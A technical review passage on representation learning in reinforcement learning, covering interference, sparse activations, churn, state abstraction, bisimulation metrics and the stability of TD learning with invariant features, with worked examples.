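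They also varied the replay buffer, the store of past transitions from which DQN draws its training batches. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) lists the usual reasons interference is a problem even within a single task: successive observations are similar, the policy keeps changing, and the agent's own estimates serve as targets. A replay buffer mainly helps with the first, by mixing old observations with new ones. If sparse features reduce interference, an agent that has them should depend less on the buffer's size.

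In Mountain Car, sparsity partly made up for a very small replay buffer but did not come close to replacing a large one. With a buffer of only 100 transitions, plain DQN reached the goal 143 times, while the agent with a penalty on squared activations reached it 531 times. When the buffer grew from 5,000 transitions to 80,000, plain DQN's total fell from 1,115 to 696, while the penalised agent's rose from 1,401 to 1,437.

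### Activation functions that are sparse by construction

A sparsity penalty has to be balanced against the rest of the loss, and it takes time to work. *Fuzzy Tiling Activations* (Pan, Banman and White, 2019) instead builds sparsity into the network with an activation function that turns one number into a vector of bins, much as tile coding does. With four bins between 0 and 1, an input of 0.3 falls in the second bin and becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The output is constant within each bin, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the layers below learn nothing. The fuzzy version lets an input partly activate nearby bins. If the activation extends 0.25 beyond each bin, 0.3 becomes (0.95, 1, 0.8, 0), which changes smoothly with the input.

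Three active bins out of four is hardly sparse, but the maximum number of active bins does not depend on the total. The experiments used 20 bins for each number, of which at most five could be active.

Pan and colleagues put this function in the last hidden layer of DQN and ran the modified agent 20 times on each of four small control problems. It learned faster and more consistently than ordinary DQN on three of them. DQN normally computes its targets with a target network, an older copy of the network, so that they don't shift with every update. The modified agent did better without one, while ordinary DQN generally did badly. This is some of the best evidence that sparse features keep bootstrap targets stable, because the agent no longer needed a target network to do so. An ordinary network with an equally wide last layer did not match the modified agent, so the extra features alone don't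 explain the gain.

The exception was LunarLander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft. The bins ran from −20 to 20, so many inputs fell into the same few bins and overlap was high. Bins from −1 to 1 worked much better. But with a range of only −0.01 to 0.01, overlap was low and performance was poor again. Pan and colleagues think the features had become too local to generalise. Another possible cause is that inputs outside the range produce no gradient, and many inputs must fall outside a range that narrow.

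Neither a sparsity penalty nor binning fully prevents interference through the encoder. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) shows that, in a network with one hidden layer, the encoder's share of the gradient product depends on the slopes of the activation function at the two inputs.

A single tanh unit shows that an update at one input can change the estimate at another even when their feature overlap is zero. Let the unit's input and output weights be 1 and its bias 0, and compare the inputs 0 and 1. The unit outputs 0 for the first and 0.76 for the second, so the feature overlap is zero. But its slopes at these inputs are 1 and 0.42, so the encoder's parameters contribute 0.42 to the inner product of the two gradients. An update at 0 changes the bias, which changes the estimate at 1.

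ReLUs avoid this problem because their slope is zero wherever their output is zero. If two inputs share no active ReLU in a network with a single hidden layer, their features don't overlap and the encoder adds no interference between them. In a deeper network, such as the one Liu and colleagues used, the two inputs can still interfere through the earlier layers.

Lan and colleagues proposed a bell-shaped activation function, which they named the elephant function:

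h / (1 + |x/a|ᵈ)

Here h is the height, a sets the width and d sets the steepness of the sides. With h = 1, a = 0.2 and d = 4, the output is 1 at an input of 0, 0.5 at 0.2 and about 0.01 at 0.6. The size of the slope drops from 5 at 0.2 to about 0.08 at 0.6. A unit therefore contributes little to the estimate when the input is far from its centre, and it passes on little of any update.

In the first test, a plain regression task, networks saw 200 points of a sine curve once each, from left to right. The network with the elephant activation function had about a hundredth of the error of networks with standard activations, measured over the whole curve. Networks trained with Liu and colleagues' sparsity penalty did only slightly better than the standard ones. In four small control problems, DQN agents with the elephant function kept performing well as the replay buffer shrank from 10,000 transitions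 towards 32, while agents with the other activations, including fuzzy tiling, got much worse.

The largest test covered ten Atari games, with 50 million frames of training and a buffer of a million transitions. The elephant function beat the alternatives in both DQN and Rainbow, a stronger agent that combines several improvements to DQN. Each result comes from five runs. The function's width needs tuning because the best value varied from about 0.1 in Battlezone to about 1.2 in Q*bert, and Lan and colleagues have no principled way to choose it in advance.

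### Measuring interference and churn

Activation overlap indicates how an update could affect other states, but it doesn't account for the size of the TD error or anything that happens in the encoder. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* measures interference directly, as the change in squared TD error, and reports that it correlates with unstable control performance across a variety of network architectures. It also describes "online-aware" algorithms designed to lower interference, which made learning more stable in several classic control problems. The correlation doesn't show whether interference causes instability or results from it, since an unstable policy brings in unfamiliar data and larger errors. The improvement from the algorithms is better evidence that interference causes some of the instability.

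Related work measures churn, the change in a network's outputs for inputs that were not in the latest training batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) distinguishes value churn, a change in the estimated values, from policy churn, a change in the actions the agent would choose. For a given TD error, value churn is roughly proportional to the gradient product, so it describes the same effect as interference, though churn includes changes that improve an estimate as well as those that worsen it.

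Policy churn matters because a small change in value can change which action is greedy. Suppose the two actions in some state have estimates of 2 and 2.2. If an update elsewhere raises the first by 0.35, the agent switches to it, although nothing new has happened in that state. Schaul and colleagues reported in 2022 that a single update to Double DQN, a variant of DQN, changed the greedy action in about 10 per cent of the states in the replay buffer. That percentage overstates the harm, because some of the switches must be between actions of almost equal value.

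Tang and Berseth argue that churn compounds over successive updates, which they call the chain effect. An update changes the values of states outside the batch, and this changes some greedy actions. The next targets use the altered values and actions, which biases the next update and causes further churn.

To limit interference, CHAIN draws a second batch of states and penalises the squared difference between the network's current value estimates for them and its estimates one update earlier. Ideally, it would penalise the change caused by the coming update, but the parameters after that update aren't available yet. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, CHAIN reduced both value churn and changes of greedy action in Double DQN. It also raised scores over six runs per game, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest.

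The results for actor-critic methods on simulated robots were more mixed. A penalty on value churn helped only slightly, and a penalty on policy churn often helped more. Tang and Berseth suggest that the target network was already keeping the values stable. CHAIN pushes gradient products towards zero whether or not they are useful, so, like very local features, it risks making the agent learn less about states it has not visited.

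### What local features cost in data

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on how much the value of one state tells the agent about others. Consider a function that is 1 at state i and 0 everywhere else, and find the closest match to it that the features can express. The squared length of that match lies between 0 and 1, and it is large when the features can single out state i. The effective dimension is the number of states, S, times the largest such value over all states:

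d = S · maxᵢ ‖P eᵢ‖²

where eᵢ is the function that singles out state i, and P projects it onto the functions the features can express. The effective dimension can be as low as the number of independent features and as high as S.

The theorem bounds the error when an agent fits k fixed features to complete returns from n randomly chosen states. The bound holds with probability 1 − p once n is at least 8d log(6k/p). The table applies this condition to a problem with 400 states at 95 per cent probability.

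| Features | Number of features | Effective dimension | Samples needed for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same value for every state | 1 | 1 | about 40 |
| 20 groups of 20 states | 20 | 20 | about 1,250 |
| One-hot: one feature per state | 400 | 400 | about 34,500 |

The constants are loose, so the ratios are more informative than the totals. One-hot features, which are equivalent to a table, can express any value function exactly, so the remaining error comes entirely from noise in the returns and is proportional to S/n. After 400 random samples, about 147 of the 400 states would still have no data.

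The middle row shows that sparse features don't necessarily require more data. Only one of the 20 features is active in each state, and updates to one group don't affect another, yet the effective dimension is just 20. Data requirements rise when each feature covers few states. With grouped states, the error depends on whether the states in each group have similar values, because the bound also includes the lowest error the features can achieve, and a larger effective dimension magnifies that term. The effective dimension is also a worst-case measure, so a single state with its own feature raises it to 400, however well the other 399 states share features.

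The theorem assumes a fixed policy, complete returns and an equal chance of sampling every state. It does not involve bootstrapping, so it captures the disadvantage of local features but not their benefit. The equal-sampling assumption is also optimistic, because an agent may avoid some states entirely, and one-hot features then leave the values of those states at their initial estimates, as with C in the five-state problem.

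Le Lan and colleagues then estimated the effective dimension of the last hidden layer in five Atari agents, including DQN and Rainbow, over 60 games. The higher an agent's score, the lower its effective dimension. Better agents therefore had features that shared more between states, which fits the earlier finding by Bengio and colleagues that Q-learning networks may share too little. However, this is weak evidence that sharing caused the higher scores, because the five agents also differ in many other ways.

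To test this more directly, Le Lan and colleagues added a loss that discourages large feature vectors to IQN, one of the five agents, and trained the agent on a fixed set of recorded play from 17 games. Average returns rose clearly, and the effective dimension was lower for the first 80 rounds of training. But the loss also stopped the features from becoming redundant, a separate problem that limits which value functions a network can express. They could not tell which effect produced the gain.

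This is compatible with the results of the elephant function, which raised Atari scores by bringing gradient products close to zero, because effective dimension and the gradient product measure different things. Effective dimension depends only on which value functions the last layer can express, so rescaling or recombining the features does not change it. The gradient product describes what one update does, and it depends on the particular features and on the encoder. A network can have features broad enough to learn from few samples and still confine most of each update to similar states, provided that the states it treats as similar have similar values.

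## Grouping states by how they behave

State abstraction lets states share a value estimate as long as the sharing does no harm, whereas sparse features avoid harm by keeping most states separate. If all the states that share an estimate have the same true value, changing how often the agent visits each one does not change the estimate. It is hard to decide how alike two states must be for this to hold while the agent is still learning.

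### What merged states must have in common

Li, Walsh and Littman distinguished five levels of state abstraction in 2006. Their paper *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises what happens when Q-learning treats each group as a single state. The table is ordered from the strictest condition to the loosest.

| What the states in a group share | Result of Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|
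| For every action, the reward and the chance of moving to each group | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q values under every policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal Q values | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Estimates may not converge if behaviour keeps changing, but the greedy policy is optimal |
| The best action only | Can converge to a policy that is not optimal |

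A theorem that Singh and Jaakkola proved with Michael Jordan in 1994 helps explain the third row. It shows that Q-learning on groups of states converges to the solution of a smaller decision process, whose rewards and transition probabilities are long-run averages over the states in each group. These averages depend on the agent's behaviour, but if all the states in a group have the same optimal Q values, averaging does not change those values. For a method that evaluates its current policy, as in Young and Sutton's analysis, the averaging argument requires the second row's condition, because two states can be equally good under the best policy but not under the current one.

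Looser conditions allow larger groups. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world in which each state also has a colour and a counter, with d possible values each. Neither affects the best route, but the colour changes the reward for one action that the agent never needs. If d is 100, each position on the grid corresponds to 10,000 states. Grouping by optimal Q values reduces these to 100, one per colour, while grouping by the best action and its value reduces them to one. Grouping by the best action alone also discards the vertical position, so the resulting policy is no longer optimal.

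*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a small example of this failure. An agent chooses twice between actions a and b, with no discounting. In the first choice, a gives a reward of 0 and leads to a good state, where either action gives 3. Action b gives 1 and leads to a poor state, where a gives 0 and b gives 1. The agent should therefore start with a, for a total reward of 3.

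Action b is a best action in both the good state and the poor one, so the loosest condition allows us to merge them. If the merged state is estimated to be worth v, then at the first choice action a looks worth v and action b looks worth 1 + v. The agent therefore chooses b whatever v is, and earns only 2. The fourth condition would have kept the two states separate, because their best actions have different values, 3 and 1.

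The features in Young and Sutton's worst-case example also meet the loosest condition. Only the choice at A matters, so every action in B, C, D and E is a best action, and any of these states may share a group. The other four conditions rule out the grouping because C is worth 2 and D is worth −1. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work when groups preserve only the best action, which fits the success of Monte Carlo policy gradient on the five-state problems.

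### Splitting groups when returns differ

Three of the five conditions refer to optimal values or actions, which the agent does not know until it has solved the problem. Some early methods therefore used recorded returns. Chapman and Kaelbling's G-algorithm (1991) and McCallum's utile distinction method (1995) start with coarse groups and split a group when its members' returns differ by more than chance would explain. Walsh and colleagues match the G-algorithm to the third condition and McCallum's method to the fourth. According to Jong and Stone, McCallum also warned that the distinctions needed to represent the best policy may not be enough for learning it.

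Splitting the group would fix the worst-case example if the agent explored. In 1,000 episodes, an agent that goes right 2.5 per cent of the time would record about 25 returns of 2 from C and 975 returns of −1 from D, and a statistical test would easily separate the two states. An agent that always goes left records returns only from D, so it has no evidence for splitting the group.

Jong and Stone's own method looks for parts of the state that the best policy can ignore. In a simulated taxi task with 500 states, it found that the passenger's destination does not matter until the passenger is in the taxi. This took 25 runs of Q-learning of about 75,000 steps each, or nearly 1.9 million steps in total. That is a lot of training to simplify a problem the agent has already solved, so Jong and Stone proposed using the groups in later, similar tasks. Because a grouping can still prevent learning,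 they used each one only inside an option, an action that lasts for several steps and that the agent can learn to avoid.

### Bisimulation as a distance

The strictest condition has the practical advantage of depending only on rewards and transitions, which the agent can observe. Two states are bisimilar if they meet it. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) illustrates this with a grid world and an exact copy of it. On every move, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of jumping to the other copy. The copy doubles the number of states but doesn't change the task, and each square is bisimilar to its duplicate.

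Exact matching is fragile, because a tiny difference in a probability makes two states count as completely different. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance called the bisimulation metric. When each action has a single possible outcome, Castro's version of the metric is

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ d(s′, t′) ]

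where R is the reward, and s′ and t′ are the states that follow s and t under action a. The definition refers to itself, as the definition of value does. We can solve it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly.

The calculation is short for the worst-case example. The reward is +1 for leaving B, −1 for leaving C or D, and +3 for leaving E. Each of these states has only one effective action, and there is no discounting. We can treat the end of the episode as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, which puts it at a distance of 1 from D and 3 from E.

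| Pair | Difference in reward | Distance between the next states | Bisimulation distance | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0 | 3 (E and the end) | 3 | 3 |
| B and E | 2 | 1 (D and the end) | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 2 | 4 (D and E) | 6 | 2 |

C and D give the same immediate reward, so a method that compared only rewards would merge them. The metric separates them because it also compares what happens next. It also separates B from E, so it detects both harmful overlaps in this example. The last row shows that the metric can greatly exceed the difference in value. B's path gives more reward at the first step and less at the second. These differences partly cancel in the return, but the metric adds their sizes.

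The distance can never be smaller than the difference in value. For a fixed policy and certain outcomes,

V(s) − V(t) = [R(s) − R(t)] + γ[V(s′) − V(t′)]

so |V(s) − V(t)| is at most |R(s) − R(t)| + γ|V(s′) − V(t′)|. If the bound already holds for s′ and t′, we can replace the last term with γd(s′, t′), and the right-hand side becomes d(s, t). The bound holds when all values and distances start at zero, and each further application of the formula preserves it. The same argument works for optimal values if we take the maximum over actions. An agent that merges only states within 0.1 of each other can therefore be sure that their optimal values differ by at most 0.1.

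When outcomes are random, the metric needs a distance between probability distributions. Ferns and colleagues use the Kantorovich distance, also called the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved between states to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose two states lead to a rewarding state with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, and otherwise to the same worthless state. If the rewarding and worthless states are 10 apart, 0.01 of probability must move a distance of 10, so the Kantorovich distance is 0.1. With equal immediate rewards and γ = 0.9, the original states are 0.09 apart, although they are not bisimilar. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives guarantees for merging nearly identical states under four kinds of abstraction.

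Finding the least total distance that the probability must move for every pair of states is slow. The number of operations grows faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states take over 10,000 times as long. Castro avoided this step by assuming that each action has a single outcome, and trained a neural network to estimate the distances from sampled pairs of transitions.

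Castro also addressed the metric's pessimism. In one of his examples, the best action is a in one state and b in another. If the best action earns 1 per step, both states are worth 10 at γ = 0.9, but the metric puts them 10 apart because it matches actions by name. Castro's on-policy metric instead compares what happens when the agent follows its current policy in both states. Under the optimal policy, the agent earns 1 at every step from either state, so the distance is 0.

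The on-policy metric is less useful to an agent that is about to change its policy, because it bounds the difference in value only under the current policy. Greedification also depends on the values of actions that this policy does not take. If a Q-network merged Castro's two states, it would have to select the same action in both, which would be wrong in one of them.

### Training features to match the distances

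Castro's network took two states' features and produced a distance. Later methods train the features themselves, so that states separated by a small behavioural distance have nearby features. Echchahed and Castro describe the motive as continuity, meaning that states with nearby features should have similar values, which makes those values easier for the value network to learn and helps it generalise to new states.

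These methods draw two stored transitions and compare the distance between the current features with a target:

|r₁ − r₂| + γ × (distance between the next features)

Suppose the features of two states are 2 apart. Their rewards are 1 and 0, and the features of their next states are 3 apart. With γ = 0.9, the target distance is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so training pushes the two states' features further apart. The target depends on the learner's own features, so this is another form of bootstrapping.

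*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares how five published methods estimate each part of the target. The methods are DBC (2020), MICo and DBC-normed (both 2021), and RAP and SimSR (both 2022). In the table, a Huber distance behaves like a squared difference for small gaps and an absolute difference for large ones.

| Method | Difference in reward | Distance between next states | Distance between features |
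|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | Huber | Formula for two predicted Gaussian distributions | Huber |
| DBC-normed | Huber | Same formula, with a deterministic prediction model | Huber, with a limit on feature size |
| MICo | Absolute | Sampled next states | Based on the angle between them |
| RAP | Its own correction | Formula for two predicted Gaussian distributions | Based on the angle between them |
| SimSR | Absolute | Samples from predicted next features | Cosine, with all features scaled to length 1 |

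All but MICo also train a model to predict the features of the next state. The Gaussian formula measures the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is related to the Kantorovich distance but takes much less computation here. Sampling is simpler still, but it changes what the method measures, because MICo draws a next state for each member of the pair independently. If a state moves to u or v with equal probability, and u and v are 10 apart, two independent draws differ half the time. Provided that u and v are each at distance 0 from themselves, comparing the state with itself then gives an average next-state distance of 5, whereas an exact bisimulation metric would give 0.

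Luo and colleagues point out several other gaps between theory and practice. All five methods approximate on-policy distances but use rewards from a replay buffer that older policies helped to fill. Errors in the prediction model also affect the target. The encoder learns from several losses, so the metric loss is only one influence on the features.

Even if the distances between features matched the bisimulation metric perfectly, they would not determine how much an update at one state affects another. Suppose D has features (10, 0) and C has features (10, 3). They are 3 apart, as the metric requires, and a linear final layer can give them any two values. But their overlap is 100, the same as D's overlap with itself, so any update at D changes both estimates by the same amount. If both weights start at 0, an agent that learns D's value of −1 without visiting C will also estimate C at −1,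 as it did with the original features.

Scaling every feature vector to length 1 removes this freedom. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their overlap, so moving them apart always reduces the overlap. SimSR scales its features this way. This link between distance and overlap may be one reason normalisation matters, although Luo and colleagues did not test that explanation.

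### How much the metric loss contributes

Many earlier experiments combined a metric loss with other changes and reported only the final score. Luo and colleagues tested the five metric methods and two baselines on 20 simulated robot tasks in which the agent receives measurements such as joint angles and 14 in which it receives images. The first baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method on which they built all the other agents. The second, DeepMDP, adds to SAC predictions of the reward and the next state's features, but has no metric loss.

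They added irrelevant noise to the observations in several ways, for a total of 370 task configurations:

- 200 configurations added random numbers to the measurements, varying either how many there were or how widely they ranged.
- 30 also mixed the noise with the useful measurements, so that no single input was free of it.
- 84 used image tasks with six kinds of background, including photographs, videos and random pixels.
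- 56 tested image agents on backgrounds that they had not seen in training.

Apart from scores, Luo and colleagues measured how well each encoder ignored the noise. They compared the average feature distance between two observations of the same underlying state with different noise, P, with the average distance between two randomly chosen observations, N. The denoising factor is

(N − P) / (N + P)

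If P is 1 and N is 4, the factor is 0.6. An encoder that ignores the noise has P = 0 and a factor of 1. The factor is 0 if the encoder places noisy versions of the same state as far apart as random pairs.

SimSR had the best scores and denoising factors on most of the measurement tasks, and RAP scored best on most of the image tasks. DBC, a common point of comparison in earlier work, was consistently the worst. Both baselines did well, even though neither uses a metric. Black-and-white video backgrounds, which earlier papers had often used to show the benefits of metric learning, were barely harder for the baselines than a plain background.

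Luo and colleagues then investigated why SimSR performed better. In one test, they added layer normalisation, which rescales each state's features to a standard mean and spread. The table shows their results averaged over six measurement tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000.

| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
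| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

Without layer normalisation, SimSR scored more than twice as much as DeepMDP. With it, DeepMDP caught up, while SimSR, whose features already had a fixed length, did not benefit. In another test, a basic version of SimSR did much worse without the self-prediction loss, which trains it to predict the next state's features. Self-prediction and normalisation therefore explain much of SimSR's success on these tasks.

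The metric loss might still have improved the features in a way that the scores did not show. To check, Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, using data collected by a SAC agent that did not use this encoder. The encoder therefore had no effect on the agent's behaviour, and every method learned from data collected in the same way. This control was needed because the denoising factor also depends on which states the agent visits.

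The isolated encoders learned to ignore some of the noise, but less than an encoder trained only on self-prediction did. Combining the two losses generally gave no better denoising than self-prediction alone. Layer normalisation greatly improved the self-prediction encoders but helped the metric encoders only modestly. MICo's factor stayed relatively low, as expected, because its distance between a state and itself can be nonzero.

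These results are strong evidence that current metric losses add no large separate benefit in this setting. They are weaker evidence against behavioural distances in general, because all five methods only approximate the on-policy metric. The experiments also used only one actor-critic algorithm, on tasks with continuous actions. Luo and colleagues left discrete actions, which DQN requires, for later work.

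### Ignoring distractions and escaping a bad policy

Removing distractions is a different problem from preventing oscillation or a bad fixed point. A robot with a video playing behind it has to treat observations that differ only in the background as the same state. Young and Sutton's agents had no distractions, and failed because their features represented different states as the same.

The denoising factor cannot detect this kind of failure. Suppose we add noise to the observations in the worst-case example, and an encoder removes all of it but still merges C with D and B with E. The distance between observations of the same state is then 0, while the average distance between random pairs is above 0, so the factor is 1, its maximum. The agent still always ends up going left. Task scores would reflect the lost reward but would not show whether oscillation, a bad fixed point or slow learning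 had caused it.

An exact bisimulation metric would keep C at least 3 away from every other state in the example. Grouping states by this metric would put each one in its own group, which brings back the table's drawback for an agent that stays on the left. That agent would also lack the transitions from C needed to calculate the distances.

Grouping can provide information about an unvisited state only if the encoder groups it with familiar states that behave like it. To do that, the encoder must have learned from other states which differences to ignore. In the tests on new backgrounds, all seven methods performed poorly on new photographs when the background had been a single photograph throughout training. They did better on new videos after training with video backgrounds, probably because a video changes during training and gives the encoder many examples of differences to ignore.

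## Features closed under the environment's dynamics

Groups of bisimilar states are closed under the Bellman backup, which replaces each state's value with the reward for some action plus the discounted value of the next state. If the states in each group have the same value before the backup, they still do afterwards, so an agent that bootstraps can represent the updated values without distinguishing states within a group. Features that do not sort states into groups can be closed in the same sense. If features are not closed, off-policy TD learning can diverge, meaning its estimates grow without limit, even when the features can express the true values exactly.

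### How two states can make TD diverge

State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are 0. γ is 0.9, and half of the agent's data comes from each state. The agent has one feature and one weight w, so setting w to 0 gives the true values whatever the feature is.

Suppose the feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and w starts at 1. The estimates are then 1 and 2, and both states have a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The TD error is 0.8 at state 1 and −0.2 at state 2. Each error changes w in proportion to the state's feature, so the average change is proportional to

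½(1 × 0.8) + ½(2 × −0.2) = 0.2

The update should move w towards 0, but it raises w. The average update is w ← w − αAw, where the iteration coefficient A is −0.2 here. With α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.02, so after 350 updates w is about 1,000 times its starting value.

If the feature is 1 in both states, the target is 0.9 and both TD errors are −0.1. A is then 0.1, and each update shrinks w by 1 per cent. After 350 updates, 3 per cent of the original error remains.

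The converging feature aliases the two states, which is harmless because their true values are equal. The diverging feature distinguishes them but fixes their estimated values in the wrong ratio. When an update at state 1 raises its estimate by 1, it also raises state 2's estimate by 2, which raises the target for state 1 by 1.8, so the gap between state 1's estimate and its target grows.

Stability also depends on how much of the data comes from each state. An agent that follows this path leaves state 1 once and then stays in state 2, where the TD errors push w back towards 0. Training on state 2 alone gives A = 0.4, and A becomes negative only when more than a third of the data comes from state 1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, who published a two-state problem of this kind in 1996, also showed that TD evaluation with linear features is stable when the data is on-policy.

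### Stability with many features

Ghosh and Bellemare (2020), in *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, extend this analysis to any number of features. They collect the features in a matrix Φ, with one row for each pair of state and action. A diagonal matrix Ξ holds each pair's share of the data, and P holds the probabilities of moving from one pair to another under the policy that the agent is evaluating. The coefficient A then becomes the iteration matrix

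A = Φᵀ Ξ (I − γP) Φ

An average TD update multiplies the difference between the current weights and TD's solution by I − αA. With a small enough step size α, this difference shrinks to zero from every starting point exactly when all the eigenvalues of A have positive real parts. Rewards do not appear in A, so they affect the solution's accuracy but not whether TD converges to it.

The table applies this test to four sets of features for the two-state problem. The first two rows are the features from above.

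| Features of state 1 | Features of state 2 | Eigenvalues of A | TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.2 | Diverges |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Converges |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 and 0.05 | Converges |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | −0.1 and −0.25 | Diverges |

The feature sets in the last two rows can both express every value function for two states, yet learning diverges with one of them. Stability therefore depends on both which value functions the features can express and how they express them. Ghosh and Bellemare attribute Baird's well-known 1995 example of divergence to this effect. Baird's features can express the same value functions as a table, but they combine the weights differently.

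To remove this complication, Ghosh and Bellemare consider orthogonal features, each with an average square of 1 over the data and an average product of 0 with every other feature. Stability then depends only on which value functions the features can express. Orthogonalising the features in the last row turns them into a rescaled table, which is stable.

### Why closed features are stable

Ghosh and Bellemare call features invariant if averaging any expressible function over the next states gives another expressible function. They proved that orthogonal invariant features are stable whatever data the agent learns from.

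The two-state problem shows why. With features 1 and 2 and w = 1, the estimates are (1, 2), and the estimates at the next states are (2, 2). The closest multiple of (1, 2) to (2, 2) is 1.2 × (1, 2), so the fit multiplies the estimates by 1.2, even though averaging over next states can never give a value above the largest estimate. Discounting by 0.9 reduces the factor to 1.08, so the estimates still grow. With the feature (1, 1), the estimates at the next states are (1, 1) again and the fit is exact. For invariant features in general, the growth factor before discounting is an eigenvalue of P or zero. Because each row of P is a probability distribution, its eigenvalues never exceed 1 in size, so discounting makes the errors shrink.

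Approximate invariance can be enough for stability, but the guarantee covers only small errors. Ghosh and Bellemare measure the error of the fit relative to the size of the function. Even in the most favourable case, their theorem guarantees stability only when this error is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The diverging feature (1, 2) has an error of 0.4.

### Schur, Krylov and successor features

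Several existing methods build features from P. The successor representation, (I − γP)⁻¹, gives the expected discounted number of future visits to each state-action pair. Multiplying it by the rewards gives the values. Its leading singular vectors are popular features because they give the closest approximation to this matrix for a given number of features. But stability requires the nonzero eigenvalues of the approximation to have positive real parts, which a small approximation error does not guarantee.

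The Schur decomposition gives an ordered list of orthogonal features. The first k features form an invariant set for any k, so they are stable however many the agent keeps. We can compute them by taking any starting features, averaging them over the next states, making the results orthogonal, and repeating.

Krylov features use the rewards as well. The first is the expected reward now, the second is the expected reward one step ahead, and so on. The features are approximately invariant if the last few rewards make the next one easy to predict. An environment with rare, distant rewards may need a very large number of features. Expected rewards at neighbouring steps tend to be strongly correlated, so learning with Krylov features can diverge unless the learner makes them orthogonal first.

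Another method, the safe Laplacian, starts from the eigenvectors of a symmetrised version of P and discards those that could cause growth. The remaining features are stable even if they are not orthogonal, but they may be unable to represent the values that matter. In the two-state problem, it discards the feature (1, 2.41) and keeps (1, −0.41). If state 2 gave a reward of 1 at every step, the true values would be 9 and 10, but the remaining feature could not make both estimates positive.

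Ghosh and Bellemare compared these methods in a grid world of 104 squares, divided into four rooms, with a reward of 1 in the top right corner and γ = 0.99. The policy being evaluated took the best action 90 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise. The data came from random walks of 50 steps starting in the bottom left room. Accuracy here means how often the estimates and the true values favour the same action.

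| Features | Stability | Accuracy and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors of the successor representation | Unstable for most small numbers of features | Accurate |
| Schur | Stable | Accurate, but needs about ten times as much data to estimate |
| Krylov | Much less stable than when orthogonalised | As accurate as when orthogonalised |
| Orthogonalised Krylov | Much more stable than the raw version | Accurate, but needs the reward function |
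| Safe Laplacian | Stable | Permanently less accurate |

Schur features need more data because P is not symmetric, and small errors in a non-symmetric matrix can greatly change its invariant sets. Orthogonalised Krylov features offered the best compromise, provided the learner knows the rewards.

Gradient descent can also find such features. Ghosh and Bellemare trained small networks with 21 linear hidden units for 100,000 updates. One network learned to predict its own features at the next step, using a copy of itself that they refreshed every 10,000 updates. Another learned to predict the rewards at each of the next 21 steps. Both learned approximately invariant, stable features. Each state-action pair had its own input, so the experiment did not test whether larger networks can find such features from images.

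### Closed features in the worst-case example

Krylov features also solve Young and Sutton's worst-case example, in which the agent always ends up going left. The first feature of each state is its own reward, and the second is the reward one step later.

| State | Reward now | Reward one step later | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 3 |

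There is no discounting, so weights of (1, 1) give the true value of every state. These features are closed, and backing up any weights (w₁, w₂) gives (1, w₁). Two backups therefore reach (1, 1) from any starting weights.

An agent that always goes left learns only from B and D. The value of D requires −w₁ = −1, so w₁ = 1. The value of B requires w₁ − w₂ = 0, so w₂ = 1. The estimate for C is then −1 + 3 = 2, although the agent has learned no values on the right path. It switches to the right path, where the same weights remain correct, and stays there.

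The features now separate C from D and let experience on the left path determine C's value, as the repair required. However, building them required knowing the rewards at C and E. The agent could have collected that information before its policy settled on going left, but an agent that had never gone right would have no data from which to learn these features.

The Krylov features succeed because they are few as well as closed. There are only two of them for four states, so data from two states fixes both weights. Closure alone would not have been enough. A table is closed under every backup, since it can express any function, but an agent that stays on the left never updates the table's entry for C.

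In the example, the agent's only choice is at A, so the transitions among the other states are the same under either policy. In most problems, though, P changes with the policy, and features that are invariant for one policy may not be invariant for the next. Ghosh and Bellemare's guarantees cover the evaluation of a single fixed policy with features that stay fixed while the agent learns its values. They note that their analysis does not cover the sequence of policies during learning or the simultaneous training of features and values.

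### Bellman completeness

Invariance concerns transitions only. Bellman completeness also includes the reward: for any weights θ, there must be weights θ′ such that

θ′·φ(s, a) = E[r + γ θ·φ(s′, a′)]

for every state s and action a, where the policy chooses a′ in the next state s′. Setting θ to zero shows that the features must be able to express the expected reward. Subtracting the reward shows that they must also be invariant. If both conditions hold, the features can express the policy's true value function, because it is the sum of the expected rewards now, one step later, two steps later and so on, each discounted and each expressible.

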